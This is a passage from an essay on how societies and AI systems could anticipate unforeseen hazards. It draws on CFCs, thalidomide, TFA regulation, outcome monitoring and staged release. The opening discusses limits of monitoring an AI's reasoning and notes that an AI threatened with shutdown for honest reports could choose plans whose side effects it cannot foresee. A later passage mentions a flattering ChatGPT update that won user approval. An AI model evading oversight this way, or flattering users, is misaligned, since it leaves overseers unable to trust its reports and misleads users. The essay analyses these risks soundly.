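An AI system can report only consequences that it has worked out. Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* concludes that people monitoring the AI's reasoning would have to predict any side effects it hasn't worked out. Wentworth doubts that asking the AI which questions to ask would solve this, because people couldn't judge its answer without knowing what matters.

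In one reply, a commenter called William_S suggested training the AI to criticize proposed actions and rewarding it whenever a criticism convinces people that they would regret the result. This is a sensible way to search for harms that nobody has named. But as he recognized, the AI might learn to make good actions sound bad, or the true consequences might be too complicated to explain.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, expected a very capable AI to track every important consequence of its plans, including human extinction. Wentworth answered with the phrase "lazy data structures", which calculate a value only when it is needed. Hobson replied that the AI could not know extinction was irrelevant to its goals without considering it. Hobson is more convincing about extinction, because it would affect almost any plan. His reasoning is much less reassuring about weakened concrete, because an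 AI designing a battery might never have a reason to calculate the battery's effect on concrete.

The commenter leogao noticed that honest reporting could make matters worse. If people will shut down an AI once it reports a harmful side effect, the AI has an incentive to choose plans whose side effects it cannot foresee. A company that fears what a study might find has a similar reason not to pay for it.

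Sometimes the information does not exist anywhere. In 1935, reading could not have revealed how much CFC was in the air, because nobody could measure it. An AI system that runs experiments can collect new facts. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that chooses questions about yeast, designs experiments for a laboratory robot and interprets the results. Such a system might discover an unexpected toxic effect, but experiments on yeast would not have revealed a danger to the ozone layer.

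Researchers also disagree about whether language models can form truly new concepts. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) examines whether some discoveries require changing the set of possible explanations. One example is physicist Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in separate amounts, which the physics of his day did not include. Zhang reports an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues in which a model studied many simulated planetary systems. Although all of them obeyed Newton's law of gravity, the model produced a different, incorrect law for each.

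Mullainathan nevertheless regards AI's 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős as a real conceptual advance, because it introduced some small new abstractions. Recognizing a hazard may not require an idea as radical as Planck's. Molina and Rowland, for example, discovered the danger from CFCs without a new law of nature.

### Blind spots that models share

A second AI system can check the first, but it may have the same gaps. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

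Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Anthropic's Sonnet, Google's Gemini and panels of people. Each model was wrong on a little over a third of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, both models would have been wrong on about 13 percent. On the questions set aside for testing, both models were wrong on 25.1 percent, while a model and a human panel were both wrong on 21 or 22 percent. Some of the overlap reflects questions that are hard for everyone, but a human panel still complemented either model better than the other model did.

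If ten AI assistants find no danger, that is much weaker evidence of safety than ten independent reviews would be, because the assistants may all have learned from the same scientific literature, which may contain nothing that suggests the hazard. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, and so should consulting people whose knowledge rarely appears in print, such as a vet who treats caged birds or a worker who handles the product every day.

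### Warnings that nobody can check yet

Evaluators may eventually face too many warnings and have few ways to test them. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that mathematicians can check a proposed solution with almost no time or expense, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Investigating every warning would stop all new products, but if evaluators in 1971 had ignored every warning they couldn't yet test, they would have ignored the danger from CFCs.

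An evaluator can start by asking the assistant to divide a warning into separate steps and to name an observation that would disprove each one. If there are four steps and the evaluator gives each an even chance of being true, independent of the others, the probability that all four are true is about 6 percent. Confirming one step raises this to 12.5 percent and confirming two raises it to 25 percent, while disproving any step rules out that pathway to harm. It makes sense to begin with the step that is easiest to test. For CFCs, that would have been whether the gas stays in the air, which Lovelock answered by taking a detector on a ship.

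If current methods can't manage even the easiest step toward testing a warning, the evaluator should record the warning with the date and the observation that would settle it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends limiting claims about AI-generated hypotheses to what the evidence supports. By that standard, the record should describe the harm as possible and untested, so that nobody later mistakes the lack of a test for evidence of safety. A written prediction also helps other people know what to look for. NASA's scientists might have taken their low ozone readings seriously sooner if someone had predicted a seasonal loss over Antarctica.

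Evaluators can check an AI assistant's record even when nobody understands its warning well enough to test the reasoning. They could give it past products whose outcomes it has not seen and count how often its unexplained warnings were right. A good record would justify delaying a product and asking its maker for more evidence, particularly if the product would be hard to withdraw. In 1961, Frances Kelsey similarly asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, although she could not say what injury she expected.

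## Safeguards that work without knowing the hazard

Before anyone has identified a hazard, regulators and companies can restrict products that would be hard to get rid of, watch for any unexplained rise in illness, and start with a small release that they can undo. Each measure would have helped with some of the four historical products but done little about others.

### Warning properties

A chemical that lasts for decades will keep having effects, good or bad, long after factories stop making it. If it also spreads around the world, builds up in living things or sells in huge quantities, any harm it does will be larger and harder to reverse. These properties show how much harm an unrecognized hazard could do, though not whether one exists.

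The European Environment Agency argues that CFCs, PCBs and MTBE showed three such signs from the start: they were new to nature, they persisted and they would disperse everywhere. It expects future surprises to be smaller if regulators screen out chemicals that persist and accumulate. The agency slightly overstates how clear the signs were for CFCs, since nobody measured how long they lasted until the early 1970s. But a chemist in 1930 knew that CFCs reacted with almost nothing, and could have inferred that they would persist and disperse.

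A known harm can also be a sign of unknown ones, as it was with asbestos and radiation. The agency warns that a lack of quick injury does not show that a substance is safe, since CFCs caused none and still did lasting damage.

European Union law sets numerical limits for some of these properties. Persistence is measured by half-life, the time in which half of a substance breaks down. The regulation on classifying chemicals, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these thresholds:

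| Property | Basic threshold | "Very" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 60 days (sea) or 40 days (fresh) | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in sediment | Over 180 days (sea) or 120 days (fresh) | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Buildup in aquatic species, relative to the water | Over 2,000 times | Over 5,000 times |
| Mobility (log Koc) | Below 3 | Below 2 |

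Koc measures how strongly a substance sticks to the organic matter in soil instead of dissolving in water, so a substance with a low Koc can easily reach groundwater. A substance counts as persistent if it exceeds any one of the half-life limits. If it reaches only the basic thresholds, regulators also need evidence that it is toxic to classify it. But a substance that is very persistent and either very accumulative or very mobile falls into a hazard class even if it has no known toxic effect.

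CFCs would probably have counted as very persistent. Hydrologists use them to date groundwater because they can last there for decades. They would not have come close to the threshold for accumulation, and their toxicity is low. Their classification would therefore have depended on whether they stick to soil weakly enough to count as very mobile, which has nothing to do with ozone. The half-life limits don't cover air, where almost all of the gas ends up. The EU has a separate class for substances that damage the ozone layer, but lawmakers could write it only after chemists had discovered the problem.

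The accumulation classes also cover only organic substances, including compounds that join a metal to carbon. Tetraethyl lead is one such compound, but asbestos is a mineral, so the classes don't cover it. A looser test would have flagged both products, because asbestos fibers stay in the lungs and lead builds up in the bones. No test of this kind would have flagged thalidomide, which breaks down in water within hours.

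Some scientists want regulators to rely much more on persistence. Under the "P-sufficient approach", as Cousins and colleagues call it, high persistence would be reason enough to regulate a chemical. *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (Cousins, Ng and colleagues, 2019) uses CFCs as one of three case studies. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, replies that regulators should also consider toxicity, accumulation, carbon footprint and the evidence of actual risk. Many lasting substances do no harm, and people often want a material because it lasts, but the association's position would have given regulators no reason to restrict CFCs before 1974.

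### A current test: trifluoroacetic acid

Manufacturers replaced CFCs with other fluorinated gases, several of which break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain carries TFA to the ground, and almost nothing in nature destroys it. Lancaster University's *CFC replacements behind hundreds of thousands of tonnes of global ‘forever chemical’* reports that CFC replacements and anesthetics deposited an estimated 335,500 metric tons of it between 2000 and 2022. TFA production from these sources may peak at any time between 2025 and 2100.

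A newer refrigerant for car air conditioners, HFO-1234yf, lasts only days in the air, so it warms the climate very little. But it turns completely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which persists in the environment. *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe May Currently See a Greater Influence* suggests that HFO-1234yf may already be a larger source of TFA over Europe than the gas it replaced. Anyone who screened only the refrigerant for persistence would have approved it. EU law avoids this mistake by requiring assessors to consider breakdown products too.

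*The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* (Arp, Gredelj and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 studies and found that TFA levels in rain, rivers, soil and plants had risen more than tenfold since before 2010. A Swiss survey detected TFA in 560 of 564 drinking water samples. Removing it usually means forcing the water through a fine membrane, which wastes about half the water. TFA builds up strongly in plants, including crops, but the law does not count it as accumulative because the legal test uses aquatic species. As with CFCs and air, the test does not cover the place where the chemical builds up.

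How dangerous this seems depends largely on how one allows for ignorance. Arp and colleagues compare two estimates of the safe level for aquatic life, both based on tests with algae. One is 560 micrograms per liter. The other is 0.12, because it starts from a lower test result and divides it by 1,000 to allow for the small number of studies. Average levels in most rivers and lakes measured since 2010 are above 0.12 and far below 560.

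Arp and colleagues also apply a test for unknown threats to the planet that MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues helped to develop in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats* (2014). A chemical poses such a threat if it has an unknown disruptive effect on a vital Earth process, nobody discovers the effect until it is global, and the pollution is hard to reverse. TFA clearly meets the third condition, but nobody can confirm in advance that it meets the first. Arp and colleagues count the first as met partly because TFA exceeds some safety limits in places, but those limits are for known effects. Their evidence shows that an unexpected effect of TFA would be serious, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't make such an effect likely.

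*Changes in tropospheric air quality related to the protection of stratospheric ozone* takes the opposing view that TFA's persistence is a minor concern, because TFA does not react with the molecules of living things and animals excrete it easily. Chemists were once reassured about CFCs for a similar reason. Still, researchers have been studying TFA since the 1990s, so it has had far more scrutiny than CFCs had in their first decades.

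In June 2026, the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) unanimously recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction because of effects on fetal development. According to ISPRA's *RAC-77* (2026), the committee also recommended classifying TFA for the first time as persistent, mobile and toxic, and as very persistent and very mobile. The European Commission has to act next, which will probably take nine to 15 months from June, Arp told Chemistry World (*Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant*).

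EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, cut the acceptable daily intake of trifluoroacetic acid from 0.05 to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight after studies showed changes in a thyroid hormone. *Trifluoroacetic acid*, from the Austrian food safety agency AGES, dates the decision to July 21. EFSA added a safety margin because nobody has properly studied long-term toxicity or cancer. For a 70-kilogram person, the new limit is about 1 milligram a day. Two liters of water at 1.5 micrograms per liter, a typical level in one German study, would supply about 0.3 percent of that, though food adds more.

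By most definitions, TFA belongs to the PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. Five European countries proposed a ban on nearly all PFAS in January 2023, and the proposal drew more than 5,600 comments (de la Flor Tejero, 2026, *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*). ECHA should deliver its final opinion by the end of 2026, according to Climate Control News' *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (2026), but carmakers and refrigerant producers are asking for more time. An industry group's white paper concluded in November that TFA poses no significant risk under realistic conditions (Bergeson, 2026, *SPAN White Paper Examines Current Science on TFA, Offers Policy Implications*).

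Screening for persistence has already worked in the sense that it drew attention to TFA decades before anyone had evidence of harm to fetuses. It may not have justified stricter action in the 1990s, because the gases that produce TFA helped the world stop using CFCs, and banning them might have delayed that.

### What outcome monitoring can detect

Outcome monitoring means watching for any excess of harm after a product is released, whatever the cause. Britain set up such a scheme in 1964 in response to thalidomide. Doctors fill in a yellow card when they suspect that a drug has hurt a patient, and they don't have to prove it or explain how.

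Monitoring often finds no injuries, and how much that proves depends on how many people were monitored. If each person has probability p of being injured, the chance that all n people escape injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, which is about 3/n when p is small. Seeing no injuries among 300 people is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 1 percent, and seeing none among 30,000 with a rate as high as 1 in 10,000. The same rule gives the figure of about 2 percent for the 134 men in the 1925 study of leaded gasoline. The rule covers only injuries that observers would have recognized and that appear during the monitoring.

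When injuries do occur, the number of people needed to notice them depends mostly on how common the same injury is without the product. Thalidomide affected about 1 in 600 newborns in Hamburg. The table compares that with an equal number of extra cases of a common disease and with a small drop in IQ:

| What changes | Without the product | With the product | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very rare limb defect | About 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 600 | About 3,800 |
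| A common disease | 10 percent | 10.17 percent | About 1,000,000 |
| Average IQ | 100 | 97.4 | About 1,050 |

The first figure is the number of births that gives a 95 percent chance of at least three cases. The other two are based on equal numbers of exposed and unexposed people and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Using a 95 percent chance for those two as well would make the contrast larger.

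The first two rows describe the same number of injured people, but noticing the common disease takes more than 250 times as many observations. A rare defect can be noticed without a comparison group because almost any cluster is suspicious. William McBride saw three babies with similar limb defects over five weeks in which his hospital delivered roughly 380 babies. At the normal rate, the chance of three or more such cases was around one in 100 million.

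A thousand children would have been enough to detect lead's effect on IQ, and researchers in the 1930s could easily have found that many. But they would also have had to think of giving intelligence tests to healthy children, measure each child's exposure, and find a group that had absorbed much less lead. Such a group became harder to find as sales of leaded products grew. Monitoring works by comparing people with one another, so it cannot reveal a harm that everyone shares.

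Monitoring can also miss diseases that take decades to appear. Following a million new asbestos workers for ten years would have revealed lung scarring but almost no mesothelioma. The European Environment Agency finds that nobody systematically followed asbestos workers, although people had called for studies of their deaths and the methods were available.

Environmental measurements revealed the damage from CFCs. Health statistics could not have done so in time, because skin cancer is common and develops slowly, and the whole world shared the same ozone layer. The British station in Antarctica had recorded ozone since the 1950s, before anyone suspected CFCs, so its scientists had a normal level to compare with the low readings of the 1980s. The agency calls the discovery essentially accidental, because it came from general research with another purpose. It concludes that long-term monitoring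 is worth paying for even when it looks unfocused.

### Staged and reversible release

A company that starts small limits how many people an unknown hazard can hurt before someone notices. Suppose it plans to sell a product to 10 million people, and the product injures one in 1,000 within a month. A first release to 10,000 people would injure about ten, compared with 10,000 if everyone bought it at once. Even if nobody in the first group is hurt, by the 3/n rule the full release could still injure up to 3,000 people, so it makes sense to grow in several steps.

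Each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. Careful use of thalidomide by a few hundred women in early pregnancy would have revealed its harm within a year. A stage would have had to last 30 years or more to reveal mesothelioma. A small release of CFCs would have done too little damage to the ozone layer to measure, however long it lasted, because the harm depended on the total amount in the air.

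Being able to stop also helps, but the benefit varies greatly:

| Product | What remained after sales stopped |
|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Pregnancies already affected, for about eight months |
| Leaded gasoline | Lead in bones and in roadside soil, for decades |
| Asbestos | Fibers in lungs and buildings, for decades |
| CFCs | Gas in the atmosphere, for a century or so |

People must also be willing to stop using a product once they learn it is harmful. The European Environment Agency says the near-monopolies of leaded gasoline, asbestos and CFCs prolonged the harm, because cheap products with little competition discouraged work on substitutes. It recommends keeping several technologies in use for the same purpose, so that society can abandon one and rely on the others. This would have worked for these products, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the hazard.

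Releases of information are the hardest to reverse. Once strangers have copied a design, such as the plans for the imaginary fusion generator, nobody can take it back.

### Acting on surprises that one can expect

People can often tell where surprises are likely, even when they can't predict what the surprises will be. Steele and Stefánsson describe an Australian conservationist who can either uproot an invasive cactus by hand or release a moth that may eat it. Her table of outcomes has a column for the moth eating the cactus and one for the moth not eating it, but none for the moth becoming a pest and eating native plants. The real moth, released in the 1920s, ate the cactus as intended, but other animals that Australians introduced to control pests turned out worse. Someone who knows that record can expect her table to be missing some outcomes.

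Steele and Stefánsson apply the same reasoning to plans to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Even supporters of these plans admit they cannot predict all the effects. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people who expect to become aware of possibilities they haven't yet thought of can take this into account while keeping most of ordinary decision theory.

A simple version adds the possible deaths from an unlisted hazard to the calculation. Suppose an old refrigerant kills ten people a year through fires and leaks, while a new one would kill two. Suppose also that the new one has a probability p of carrying an unlisted hazard that would kill D people a year. The new refrigerant is still better on average if 2 + p × D is less than 10. If D is 1,000, p must be below 0.8 percent. Nobody can measure p or D for a hazard they haven't thought of, but the record of similar products is some guide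 to p, and how long the refrigerant persists, how far it spreads and how widely it is used are some guide to D.

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2013), Simon Grant and John Quiggin treat it as a rule of thumb for people who know that their list of possibilities is incomplete. Such people rule out options that seem especially open to unpleasant surprises, then pick the best of the rest. This can produce better results than choosing the option that scores highest against the possibilities they have listed.

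The rule depends on surprises being mostly bad, but some are good. Doctors now use thalidomide to treat a complication of leprosy and a cancer of the bone marrow. But unexpected harm from a persistent chemical is much harder to undo than a missed benefit, which people can usually still have later.

### What precaution costs

The European Environment Agency similarly argues that society loses only time from a false alarm, because regulators can lift a restriction once research clears the product. They cannot correct the mistake of doing nothing if the harm is irreversible. The agency also considers false alarms rare, though its count is disputed.

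Delay can do some people irreversible harm. In 1929 methyl chloride leaking from home refrigerators killed several people in Chicago. CFCs ended that danger. A regulator who held CFCs back until scientists understood every risk would have waited 44 years, while people kept using flammable or poisonous gases.

A better option than approving or banning CFCs outright would have been to allow them in sealed refrigerators, require repairmen to recover the gas, and prohibit its use in spray cans. That would have kept the main safety benefit and prevented much of the pollution. The only justification regulators would have needed was that nobody should deliberately release a nearly indestructible gas for hair spray. Arp and colleagues suggest applying the same idea, known as essential use, to the sources of TFA.

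### Applying the safeguards to AI output

The EU's thresholds apply to a new chemical whether a person or an AI system designed it, so the same screening for warning properties can be applied directly to AI-designed materials and drugs. Software has rough equivalents of these properties. A small piece of code copied into thousands of programs is widespread and hard to remove, and a reviewer can establish this without knowing of any flaw in the code. Advice and ideas have no measurable half-life, but reviewers can still ask how many people will receive them and whether anyone could take them back.

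Monitoring is harder, because the 3/n rule assumes n trials of the same thing. If an AI system designs 1,000 different bridges and none falls down, their average failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. But each design has been tried only once, and the other 999 bridges provide little evidence about an unusual feature that only one of them has. With chatbots, the problem may instead be too little variation. If most people use the same few models and those models slightly weaken some mental skill, researchers may find too few nonusers to compare with users, as happened with lead.

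AI companies already release models in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, watching for misuse after each step. It could not undo the last step, since anyone could download the model and keep it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it at any time. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it began removing an overly flattering ChatGPT update three days after releasing it. The company had first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. The trial did not reveal the problem because it measured approval, which flattery increases.

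After a company withdraws a model, the programs the model wrote keep running and the designs it produced stay in use. A company that wants to be able to reverse a release therefore has to control these products as well as the model.

Laws on reporting AI incidents differ in how much they depend on known hazards. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of critical safety incidents, such as loss of control over a model that leads to injury or death. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its result, including death, serious damage to health, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU definition is better suited to unknown hazards, because it covers a familiar injury even if nobody had imagined how AI could cause it.

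Either law works only if someone connects the injury to an AI system. Widukind Lenz lost time in 1961 because some medicines contained thalidomide that their labels didn't name. Doctors treating 20 people for an illness caused by an AI-designed floor coating would have the same difficulty unless the manufacturer had recorded where the design came from and which other products used it.
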